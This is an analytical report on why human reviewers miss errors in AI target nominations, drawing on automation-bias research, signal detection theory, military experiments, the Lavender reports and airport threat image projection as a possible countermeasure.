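# Countermeasures against complacency in human review of AI targeting recommendations

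## How people reviewing AI target nominations come to miss errors

Some armed forces now use AI software to help them find targets. The software sorts through imagery, intercepted communications and other data, and proposes a person, object or place to attack. Each proposal is called a nomination, and a human reviewer approves or rejects it before it moves towards a strike. This software is a decision-support system because it recommends actions but a person formally decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without human input once someone has activated it.

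Human review of AI target nominations depends on the reviewer catching the software's mistakes. A false nomination is one the reviewer should reject because the software has misidentified the target, the information is out of date, or the target is protected, such as a hospital. Research on pilots, plant operators, radiologists and airport screeners gives reason to doubt that people catch such mistakes reliably, especially when the machine is usually right. Proposed remedies include planting false nominations in the queue and requiring a second source of evidence. Which of them can work depends on why reviewers miss errors.

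### From sensor to approval

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, condense the published doctrine of several armed forces into a four-phase cycle: commanders set goals; staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack; a unit carries out the mission; and analysts assess its effect. In practice, the phases overlap and loop back. An AI system can contribute at several points by flagging information, forecasting events such as enemy troop movements, or recommending an action.

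*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) divides targeting into steps that include identifying, analysing, tracking, vetting and approving a target. These steps use data such as satellite imagery, communications, audio signals and biometric records.

Suppose the software nominates a house as a weapons store. A drone has filmed vans unloading there at night, and a phone that intelligence officers link to a fighter has connected nearby on four evenings. The software compares this pattern with those in its training data and computes a score. The score exceeds a preset threshold, so the house enters the review queue. The reviewer's screen shows an address, a category, a few images and perhaps a confidence score. The reviewer looks at the screen and presses a key to approve the nomination. Planners still have to choose a munition and estimate the harm to civilians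 before any strike, but the nomination reaches everyone who handles it next already labelled "weapons store".

That is a simplified case, and real screens are mostly secret. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that without privileged access it is hard to determine what part an AI system played in any particular use of force.

The reviewer can check whether the images show vans and crates, when the footage was taken (if the screen displays the date), and whether there is a clinic next door (if someone has kept the map current). Careful checking of this kind may reveal that the software has picked the wrong building. But nobody can rewatch the hundreds of hours of footage that the software processed. The reviewer also cannot easily retrace how the software weighed the phone against the vans, because in many machine-learning systems the path from input to output is hard to follow. And because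 nothing on the screen would show that the fighter gave his phone to a cousin last month, a reviewer who studies the screen for an hour will approve that nomination just like one who studies it for ten seconds.

A false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead straight to an attack, but Blanchard and Bruun point out that one by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. The reviewer is therefore a safeguard in principle, but Blanchard and Bruun worry that over-reliance leads reviewers to passively approve whatever the system recommends.

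### Complacency, automation bias and algorithm aversion

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, so a clerk who rarely checks a nearly perfect spell-checker is not complacent. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experimental literature and found complacency when people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. A reviewer who also has to answer a radio and update a log works under those conditions.

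Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no prompt. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A reviewer who approves a bakery as a target because the software classed it as a weapons store makes an error of commission. If the software normally warns of nearby schools but fails to do so this time, a reviewer who doesn't check the map because no warning appeared makes an error of omission.

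The best-known demonstration that people follow wrong automated advice despite contrary evidence comes from a flight simulator. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, even though their own instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Researchers have since run experiments on deference to AI with soldiers and cadets.

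Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish between weak and strong automation bias. Weak automation bias is following the machine without consulting readily available evidence that contradicts it. They liken this to complacency and regard it as a form of negligence. Strong automation bias is following the machine while aware of the contradicting evidence, which they describe as deference to the machine as a higher authority. Their military example is the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the 2003 Iraq war, killing three aircrew. By their account, the operators accepted the system's classification of the aircraft as threats although they had seen that some displays were incorrect.

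A reviewer with weak bias would reject the bakery after opening the second image, so a measure that gets the reviewer to open it will help. A reviewer with strong bias has already opened it, so showing more evidence will do little unless it also changes how much the reviewer trusts the software.

Psychologists disagree about whether people miss a machine's errors mainly because they trust it too much or because they want to save effort. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both complacency and automation bias to overtrust, meaning more trust than the machine's reliability justifies. Linda Skitka and colleagues, in work from 2000 that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, put more weight on people using the machine's output to avoid searching for evidence themselves. They found only a weak link between believing that computers are superior and making errors of commission. Their earlier experiments, in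 which all the relevant data were easy to see, had found a strong link. Both results would make sense if errors depend on trust when the evidence is easy to see and on effort when it is hard to find. Reviewers would then tend to miss errors for different reasons depending on whether a targeting screen shows the contradicting image beside the recommendation or three clicks away.

Reviewers can also miss errors without a heavy workload. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues cite, found automation bias in people with a single task, such as reading scans for cancer. Freeing reviewers from other duties should reduce the kind of complacency Parasuraman and Manzey describe, but it will not eliminate automation bias.

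Some failures at the review step belong under neither heading. Press reports on Lavender, a system that produced lists of potential targets for the Israel Defense Forces in Gaza, describe analysts approving names after a few seconds each. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if those analysts had no time to verify anything, the resulting deaths are due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias. Redesigning the review screen will not fix the problem when a commander allows only five seconds per nomination.

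People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even though it is correct or better than the alternative. Jovchevski and colleagues cite 2015 work by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues on how people discount or override an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it demonstrably outperforms human judgement. Kahn and colleagues count an incident with the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as a case in which bias against automation caused harm. In a targeting queue, aversion leads reviewers to reject valid nominations, so a remedy that only made them suspicious of everything would replace one kind of error with another.

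### Why a more reliable machine is harder to check

The problem may not shrink as the software improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing about chemical plants and flight decks, where designers automated what they could and left people to monitor the rest.

Lisanne Bainbridge argues in "Ironies of Automation" that people cannot stay alert for long when monitoring for a rare event, however motivated they are. She cites vigilance experiments that put the limit at about half an hour. She adds that operators will not monitor a system effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long period. Managers used to make operators log readings to keep their attention on the system, but she notes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

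Bainbridge pointed out that a firm automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well. If the computer processes more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". Skills also decay without use, and later monitors who never did the work by hand will not acquire the knowledge of those who did. She suggested that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training.

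The boredom of the control room only partly applies to a person approving nominations. A plant operator watches dials on which nothing happens, while a reviewer has to answer every nomination and so is never idle. But a reviewer can come to answer without thinking, just as an operator can fill in a log without thinking. The difficulty of checking a machine that outperforms people applies more strongly. An army adopts the software because analysts cannot get through the data themselves, and the reviewer then has to judge its output from a small extract of those data. Recruits who have only ever approved the software's nominations may also lack the ability to recognize a weak target file, which analysts gained from years of building files by hand.

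Bainbridge's answer to the monitoring problem was the automatic alarm. Plants can use alarms because engineers know what temperature is too high, but most false nominations have no equivalent limit that could trigger one. If a program could recognise that a nominated building was a bakery, developers would build that check into the targeting software, and the nomination would never reach the review queue. Reviewers therefore see the errors that the software could not recognise, and as the software improves, those errors become fewer and probably less obvious.

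### Review as a problem of signal detection

Signal detection theory predicts a further effect of fewer errors. Engineers developed the theory for radar in the mid-20th century, and psychologists soon adopted it. It describes any task in which someone must distinguish one kind of event from another that resembles it. In target review, the event to detect is a false nomination.

Each nomination arouses some degree of suspicion in the reviewer, usually little if it is valid and more if it is false, but the two ranges overlap. In the standard version of signal detection theory, suspicion follows a bell curve for each group, and the two curves have the same width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"). At a d′ of zero, the reviewer cannot tell false nominations from valid ones. The reviewer also needs a criterion, the level of suspicion at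 which they start rejecting nominations. Sensitivity depends on the evidence and how well the reviewer uses it, while the reviewer sets the criterion by choice or habit.

Where should the criterion lie? To keep the total cost of errors as low as possible, the reviewer should reject a nomination only when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a false nomination as from a valid one, where

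β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a wrongful rejection / cost of a missed false nomination)

and p is the share of nominations that are false. For the bell curves just described, the catch rate, meaning the share of false nominations that the reviewer rejects, then comes to Φ(d′/2 − ln β / d′), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table gives the results for a reviewer with a d′ of 2.

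| Share of nominations that are false | Cost of a miss, in wrongful rejections | β | Ideal catch rate | False nominations missed per 1,000 | Valid nominations rejected per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 84% | 79 | 79 |
| 10% | 1 | 9 | 46% | 54 | 16 |
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 10% | 9 | fewer than 1 |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 44% | 6 | 16 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.99 | 84% | 2 | 158 |

As an AI system's nominations become more accurate, even a perfectly attentive reviewer of unchanged ability will catch a smaller share of the false ones. If approving a false nomination is as bad as rejecting a valid one, an ideal reviewer catches about 46% of false nominations when 10% of all nominations are false, but only about 10% when 1% are. With 99 valid nominations for every false one, a merely suspicious nomination is still probably valid, so only overwhelming evidence justifies rejecting it.

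That result depends on giving the two errors equal weight, which is hard to defend in targeting. A wrongful rejection may let an enemy fighter escape, which can also lead to deaths, though the target will often come up again. Approving a false nomination can kill people who should never have been on the list. If missing a false nomination is weighted ten times as heavily as a wrongful rejection, the ideal catch rate returns to about 44%. At a hundred times, it rises to 84%, but the reviewer then rejects 158 valid nominations in every thousand. If commanders don't choose a weighting, each reviewer has to choose one alone, and pressure for speed will push reviewers towards approval.

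Greater sensitivity (d′) lets a reviewer catch more false nominations while wrongly rejecting fewer sound ones. If 1% of nominations are false and a miss is treated as ten times as bad as a wrongful rejection, raising d′ from 2 to 3 lifts the ideal catch rate from 44% to 77% and cuts wrongful rejections from 16 to about 12 per thousand. Lowering d′ to 1 reduces the catch rate to 4%. Complacency fits into the theory as a loss of sensitivity, because a reviewer who skips half the evidence lowers his or her own d′.

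Overtrust can be treated as a wrong belief about p, the share of nominations that are false. Suppose that 10% are false, but the software's reputation leads the reviewer to believe that only 1% are. With equal costs and a d′ of 2, the reviewer will approve about 90 of every 100 false nominations, compared with 54 for a reviewer who knows the true rate. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake. Under the same assumptions, a reviewer who thinks half of all nominations are false, when only 1% are, will reject 16% of the valid ones. Such beliefs are hard to correct on the job because reviewers may never learn which of their approvals were wrong.

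Signal detection theory is useful mainly because it lets experiments measure a reviewer's ability to tell wrong nominations from correct ones (d′) separately from their willingness to reject a nomination (β). The theory is a simplification, since reviewers do not compute a β and their suspicion does not follow two bell curves. For the borrowed phone, d′ is close to zero, though it may differ for other errors.

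### Missing what is rare

The experiments on rarity come from the study of visual search, where a "target" is whatever the searcher is trying to find. For a reviewer of AI nominations, that is a false nomination in the queue, not the enemy. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search displays somewhat like what airport baggage screeners see. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in a hundred did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. Wolfe and his co-authors suggested that people who repeatedly and correctly answer "nothing there" give up each search a little sooner.

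Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a variation of the experiment. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds, over 1,400 trials each. Ten of them worked under the usual rules, and their misses rose from 10% when half the displays held a tool, to 19% at one in ten and 31% at one in fifty. Their false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.22% to 0.06%. Signal detection formulas applied to these averages give a d′ of about 3.7 at all three levels. That figure is rough because it pools ten people and very few false alarms, but it suggests that the observers could tell tools from other objects equally well throughout, and that their criterion for reporting a tool became stricter as tools became rarer.

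The other ten observers could press a key to take back their previous answer. They missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. So in many cases they had seen the tool and pressed the wrong key out of habit. This complicates the idea that reviewers weigh the odds and decide a suspicious item is probably harmless, because a reviewer who had done that would have no reason to take the answer back. A shifted criterion can reflect either sound judgement or a key press that was already under way. Fleck and Mitroff also cite later work by Wolfe's group in which penalties for very fast answers slowed observers down but left misses fairly high, so haste cannot be the whole explanation.

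The effect also occurs in trained people, though the evidence is less consistent. WBUR (2011) reported that radiologists missed 12% of cancers when they read 100 cases in one sitting, half of them with cancer, but missed 30% in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare. The cases included many difficult ones, and Wolfe warned against reading the 30% as a measure of the radiologists' everyday performance. The comparison is still informative because the radiologists found the same cancers in the sitting that they had missed in the clinic. An earlier radiological study, cited by Fleck and Mitroff, found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) lists radiologists, airport screeners and drivers among those who miss more when what they need to notice is rare, and describes the effect as stubborn.

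People may also miss rare targets because they get bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of 1,420 displays. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more Ts, and minds wandered more when Ts were rare. In most of the statistical comparisons, knowing how rare the Ts were did little to help predict misses once the researchers had accounted for mind wandering.

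Dewis and colleagues conclude that rarity produces the prevalence effect partly through mind wandering and partly on its own. Models without a direct effect of rarity performed slightly better, which would suggest that the effect is mostly a matter of inattention, but that would not easily explain two decades of other results. The study also relied on people's reports of their own thoughts, and the researchers did not control whose mind wandered. Spotting a T is easy, and they suspect that inattention could matter more in a harder search.

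Reviewers miss some false target nominations because they respond rationally to how rare these are, and others because they are inattentive. The two causes need different remedies. A reviewer who approves doubtful nominations because nearly all of them turn out to be valid will not catch more errors by concentrating harder. That reviewer needs better evidence, different instructions about how serious a miss is, or a queue in which false nominations are less rare. A reviewer who is distracted, or who presses "approve" before thinking the decision through, needs a break, an interruption or a chance to reverse the decision. Better evidence will not help this reviewer until he or she looks at it.

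A shifted criterion and mind wandering produce different patterns of error. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, misses rose and false alarms fell as targets became rarer, as expected when a criterion shifts. In Dewis and colleagues' experiment, mind wandering raised both. An army could look for these patterns among its own reviewers only if it knew which of the nominations they had approved were false, and in ordinary operations it mostly does not.

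## What experiments with military personnel show about deference to targeting AI

Experimenters can measure how often people accept a machine's errors because they decide in advance when it will be wrong. Three research teams have recently put AI recommendations in front of American cadets, Israeli military personnel and Australian trainee officers, and none found much deference. Press reports from Gaza, however, describe analysts approving names within seconds. The two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments were short and in at least one of them the machine was wrong about half the time, while the analysts in Gaza may have skipped checks that their commanders no longer required.

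### How often wrong advice misled West Point cadets

The most direct measurement comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians of similar age and education. All participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback.

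In each of the ten scored rounds that followed, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to assess a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the whole survey.

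Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias using only AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could find the right answer by comparing the picture with a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these trials, and civilians did so in 9.0%.

Those percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include the trials in which the AI was right, which were about half of the total. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice, and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI, and background in AI, the rates roughly doubled to 8.3% and 18.2%.

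| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch on correct advice, share of all easier trials with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

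Even the higher figures leave out some of the errors that a reviewer would miss. If a cadet misread the aircraft and the AI then gave the same wrong answer, the researchers did not count it as automation bias, because the cadet had not switched answers. In a targeting queue, it would still be a missed false nomination. If cadets were as accurate in the easier rounds as in practice, they started with a wrong answer in 23% of trials. They gave up a right answer in about another 8% of the trials with wrong advice, so they finished wrong in about 31% of those trials and caught roughly 70% of the AI's errors. The same calculation for civilians gives about one third.

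The practice scores also make the two groups hard to compare. The task had two possible answers, so the civilians' 52% is close to chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice from a system that others have supposedly tested, so it seems unfair to call that bias. The gap between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

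Skill also distorts the comparison in the other direction. The cadets started with more right answers, so they had more to abandon when given wrong advice. Dividing the adjusted rates by the practice scores suggests that cadets gave up about 11% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and civilians about 35%. So the cadets probably did resist wrong advice better, though it is less clear why.

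The civilians had also answered the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because recognising an aircraft takes no knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI had hardly changed. They acknowledge, though, that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI must come from those three years. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, who earned a tiny amount of course credit. The civilians came from nine countries. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training is a likely reason for the difference but say they cannot prove it.

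The larger survey from which the civilians came suggests that training may affect deference, though not in a simple way. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults and found that those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. People with a little more knowledge were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. An army that gives its reviewers a one-day introduction to AI might therefore make them more deferential. The West Point comparison doesn't confirm this, since background in AI did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, but it involved far fewer people and did not test for this pattern.

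### Whether the cadets distrusted the machine

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct advice, in 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians', which makes it look like a much bigger problem than following wrong advice. These figures may be inflated, because the researchers count people as following advice only if they switched answers. A cadet who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and then saw that the AI agreed, had no reason to switch.

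Kahn and colleagues describe the analysis as covering only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, which would exclude trials where the two already agreed. The totals do not fit that description. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, there should be about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind, and the percentages are based on 516. About half of those, roughly 258, came with correct advice, so the reported 229 rejections would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. It is far more likely that in most of those 229 trials the cadet already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues also warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own first answer.

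The cadets' response to how the adviser was described is better evidence of their trust. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still being tested. For civilians, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Neither group treated AI advice significantly differently from human advice.

Kahn and colleagues interpret this as good calibration, meaning that the cadets matched their trust to the system's reliability. But the experimenters randomised both the system's description and whether its advice was right, so the "tested" advice that cadets gave extra weight to was no more accurate than the rest. Trusting a well-tested system more makes sense in ordinary life, where such a system usually is better. Still, an army that tells its reviewers how well the software did in trials should expect them to follow more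 of its errors as well as more of its correct nominations.

### Approving a strike on a machine's word

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tests a decision closer to a reviewer's than identifying aircraft in a survey, where a mistake harms nobody even in the imagined scenario. The researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of the researchers, the legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, summarises the findings in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, and the difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians.

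According to Shereshevsky, more detailed information about the nomination eliminated this gap. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, makes the more cautious claim that explanations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

The researchers conclude that they found no automation bias, but they compared how often people approved nominations from each source. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary describes any nomination as correct or false, or gives the share of false nominations that reviewers caught. If reviewers approved 90% of the officers' nominations and 80% of the software's without opening any images, the comparison would show aversion to the software, yet reviewers would still approve about four out of five of its false nominations.

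For the same reason, it is hard to say whether closing the gap was an improvement. The gap can close because people approve more of the software's nominations or because they approve fewer of the officers'. In the first case, some of the additional approvals could be mistakes. If the software is less reliable than an experienced officer, some reluctance to approve its nominations is justified and should not be called algorithm aversion.

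*Black Box Warfare* is more informative about the effect of high stakes. Its Israeli participants were most reluctant to rely on the machine when many civilians could die. This fits earlier research, cited by Shereshevsky, in which people became more reluctant to rely on machines as the stakes rose. The engineer Mary Cummings proposed the opposite mechanism, moral buffering, in which people shift part of the responsibility for a decision that might haunt them onto a machine. On her account, a reviewer might defer most readily when many civilians could die. The participants' decisions would not kill anyone, however, so anticipated guilt was unlikely to influence them much. Moral buffering may appear only when the strikes are real.

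Reviewers can be averse to a machine's nomination only if they know that a machine produced it, as the experiment's participants did. But senior commanders in the Israeli army's intelligence directorate did not know whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, according to a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald. One former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports knew. If this reporting is accurate, the people who approved the targets may not have shown the caution seen in the experiment.

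### Ignoring labels on a video feed

The two studies above gave participants a recommendation to accept or reject. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested a less direct form of AI input, the labels that object-recognition software places on a video image. In 2024 they asked 81 cadets and trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each participant watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person came into view, and could click a mouse to shoot. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

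In the first set of clips the person carried a rifle or a camera, and in the second a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and words that imitated the software's labels and were either correct or incorrect. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether participants made the right decision, but what the person was carrying often did.

With 81 participants, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect. For correct labels in the second set of clips at the higher video resolution, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of a right decision runs from about a quarter below the average for all the labelling conditions to more than three times that average. Judging by the published model, participants also made the right decision in roughly 95% of those clips, so the labels could hardly have improved their performance.

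The first set of clips left much more room for improvement. If the model is an ordinary logistic one, its estimates for the higher resolution imply that participants chose correctly about 93% of the time when the person held a rifle but only about 29% of the time when the person held a camera, meaning they shot most of the people with cameras. Correct labels did not noticeably help. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people trusted their own eyes over the software. If so, they avoided automation bias, but their own judgment in these clips seems to have been poor.

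Ignoring a machine has also had deadly results outside the laboratory. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

Dobos and colleagues told their participants that the labels could be wrong, and they think this may have led people to disregard the labels altogether. A reviewer whose software has been right for months has had a different experience. It was also easier for the gunners to trust their own eyes, because they could watch the person walk towards them, whereas no image of the nominated house would show who was carrying the phone.

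### The reports of 20-second reviews in Gaza

The reports on Lavender are the strongest public suggestion that military reviewers rubber-stamp AI output. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an account based on intelligence sources, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male (reproduced in Longreads, 2024). According to Abraham, the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists and did not require them to examine the underlying intelligence.

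The 20-second figure first came from one person describing their own practice. A later article, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, attributes it to intelligence officers in general and adds that they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. The check they describe would catch very few of those errors, because it can show that a target is a woman but not whether a man is a militant.

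The Israeli army rejects this account. The IDF told the *Guardian* that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system in question as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The directives do not show whether analysts followed them in October 2023. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the army's systems.

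The *Washington Post* investigation supports parts of both accounts. Vetting recommendations from Lavender and its sister system, the Gospel, took between three minutes and five hours, much longer than 20 seconds. But three people familiar with Lavender said it did score individuals on their likelihood of being militants. Before the war, analysts needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction. The army cut this to one when the war began, according to two people, and a soldier said that some poorly trained colleagues attacked people without corroborating the predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target be male.

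Kahn and colleagues cite the same investigation to call the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". They attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. That explanation fits the reports of relaxed rules, but the investigation does not refute the claim that some analysts checked almost nothing. Practice could have varied between units, or within the same unit between October and December. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) likewise finds the sources' and the army's accounts at least partly compatible, since a system that gathers data on people can still serve as a target list if nobody properly analyses its output.

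Even if the harshest claims are all true, there is another reason besides lack of time to doubt that this was automation bias. The analysts reportedly knew that about one name in ten was wrong, so they did not overestimate the machine. In signal detection terms, commanders had set an extremely high criterion for rejecting a name, and the analysts applied it. If the rules require analysts to check only whether a target is male, those who check nothing else are following the rules. Some analysts may also have trusted Lavender too much, but the reports do not contain enough information to distinguish them from colleagues who had doubts and approved the names anyway.

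### What a short experiment cannot test

A reviewer becomes complacent after the machine has been right for a long time, and none of the experiments described here reproduced those conditions. The West Point cadets received advice that was wrong about half the time, which let the researchers collect roughly 258 easier trials with wrong AI advice from 236 people. If only 1% of the advice had been wrong, they would have needed almost 26,000 easier trials to collect the same number, or about 109 per cadet. With ten rounds each at that error rate, nine out of ten cadets would never have seen an error.

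The error rate probably affects how people behave, as well as how large an experiment has to be. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This agrees with Bainbridge's argument about reliable machines. The visual search experiments that found many more misses when targets were rare gave each participant about 1,400 displays.

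A targeting reviewer could reach such numbers within weeks. Israel's former chief of staff Aviv Kohavi said that the army's analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and that its AI system generated 100 a day. If a reviewer handled 100 nominations a day and 1% were false, the reviewer would see one false nomination a day on average, and none on about 37% of days. After a month, the reviewer would have seen about 3,000 nominations, perhaps 30 of them false, and might not have learned which ones.

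Unlike reviewers, cadets identified each aircraft before they saw any advice, so they had already examined the evidence and settled on an answer. A reviewer sees the label as soon as the nomination appears and has to decide whether to disagree with it. The West Point procedure may therefore have prevented some of the deference it was meant to measure. It also could not detect any errors of omission, because participants had no chance to correct an answer when they received no advice.

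The cadets had only 7 or 10 seconds for each aircraft, but they worked for just a few minutes, with no radio to answer and no officer pressing them about the length of the queue. Nobody would die because of a wrong answer. Taking part in research may also have made participants in all three studies more careful than they would be at the end of a night shift. Cadets are also at the start of their careers. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers, who might be more or less prone to deference, and propose team experiments to test the effect of orders to trust the software.

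The experiments weaken the claim that soldiers defer to AI simply because it is AI. The cadets treated human and machine advice much alike, and the Israeli participants preferred the human source. It remains unknown how carefully either group would check a target nomination after reviewing many others, and finding out would require inserting known errors into a long working shift. Airport security services already do something similar when they insert fake images of weapons into real X-ray scans of luggage.

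## Planted test images in airport screening and their effect on detection

The idea of planting false signals in monitoring work is older than X-ray screening of hand luggage. In 1964 the British psychologist Donald Broadbent noted that people had often suggested it to make radar monitors and industrial inspectors more efficient. A radar monitor may watch a screen for hours before an aircraft appears, and artificial signals would give them more to find.

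Vigilance experiments suggested that a few artificial signals might not be enough. W. P. Colquhoun reported in 1961 that detection depended on the share of events that were signals, not just on the number of signals per hour. If so, an inspector who sees ten faulty parts an hour among 100 will catch more of them than one who sees ten among 1,000. Planting five more an hour on the busier line would raise their share only from 1% to 1.5%. In a later simulation of camera surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and a smaller share when threats came more often, according to FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013).

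The early vigilance findings apply only partly to luggage screening. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments were brief, whereas a luggage image stays on view until the screener moves on. A radar monitor who looks away for two seconds may miss a blip for good, but a screener can look at the same image again.

By the 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing test images to plant in airport screening. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, planned trials in San Francisco, Atlanta and Manila on a scanner that flags possible explosives and leaves a person to judge each alarm. Judging these alarms is closer to reviewing AI target nominations than ordinary luggage screening is. Cormier and Fobes wanted to know whether planted images keep screeners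 vigilant and whether the images can be used to measure each screener's performance. Researchers have since answered the question about measurement much better than the one about vigilance.

### From image library to score

The method, called threat image projection (TIP), starts with a library of X-ray images of bombs, guns, knives and other prohibited items. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues studied a European airport where each of two types of X-ray machine had a library of about 1,000 images. Each item appeared from four angles, so a library covered only about 250 items. More than half the images showed homemade bombs. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year.

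While a passenger's bag is on the screen, the software may pick a random image from the library and insert it at a random position in the X-ray of the bag. It adjusts the image's colour and brightness to suit the materials it overlaps. Airports typically do this to 1–4% of bags, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023). The European airport did it to 2.9%. Some systems for checked luggage instead show a complete, prepared X-ray of a bag containing a weapon.

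The screener knows that the airport plants images but not which bags contain one. When the screener sees something suspicious and presses a button, a message immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the planted image disappears and the screener must examine the bag again, because it could also contain a real weapon. If not, staff search the bag by hand or check it for traces of explosives. If the screener misses a test image, a message appears after a set time to report the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

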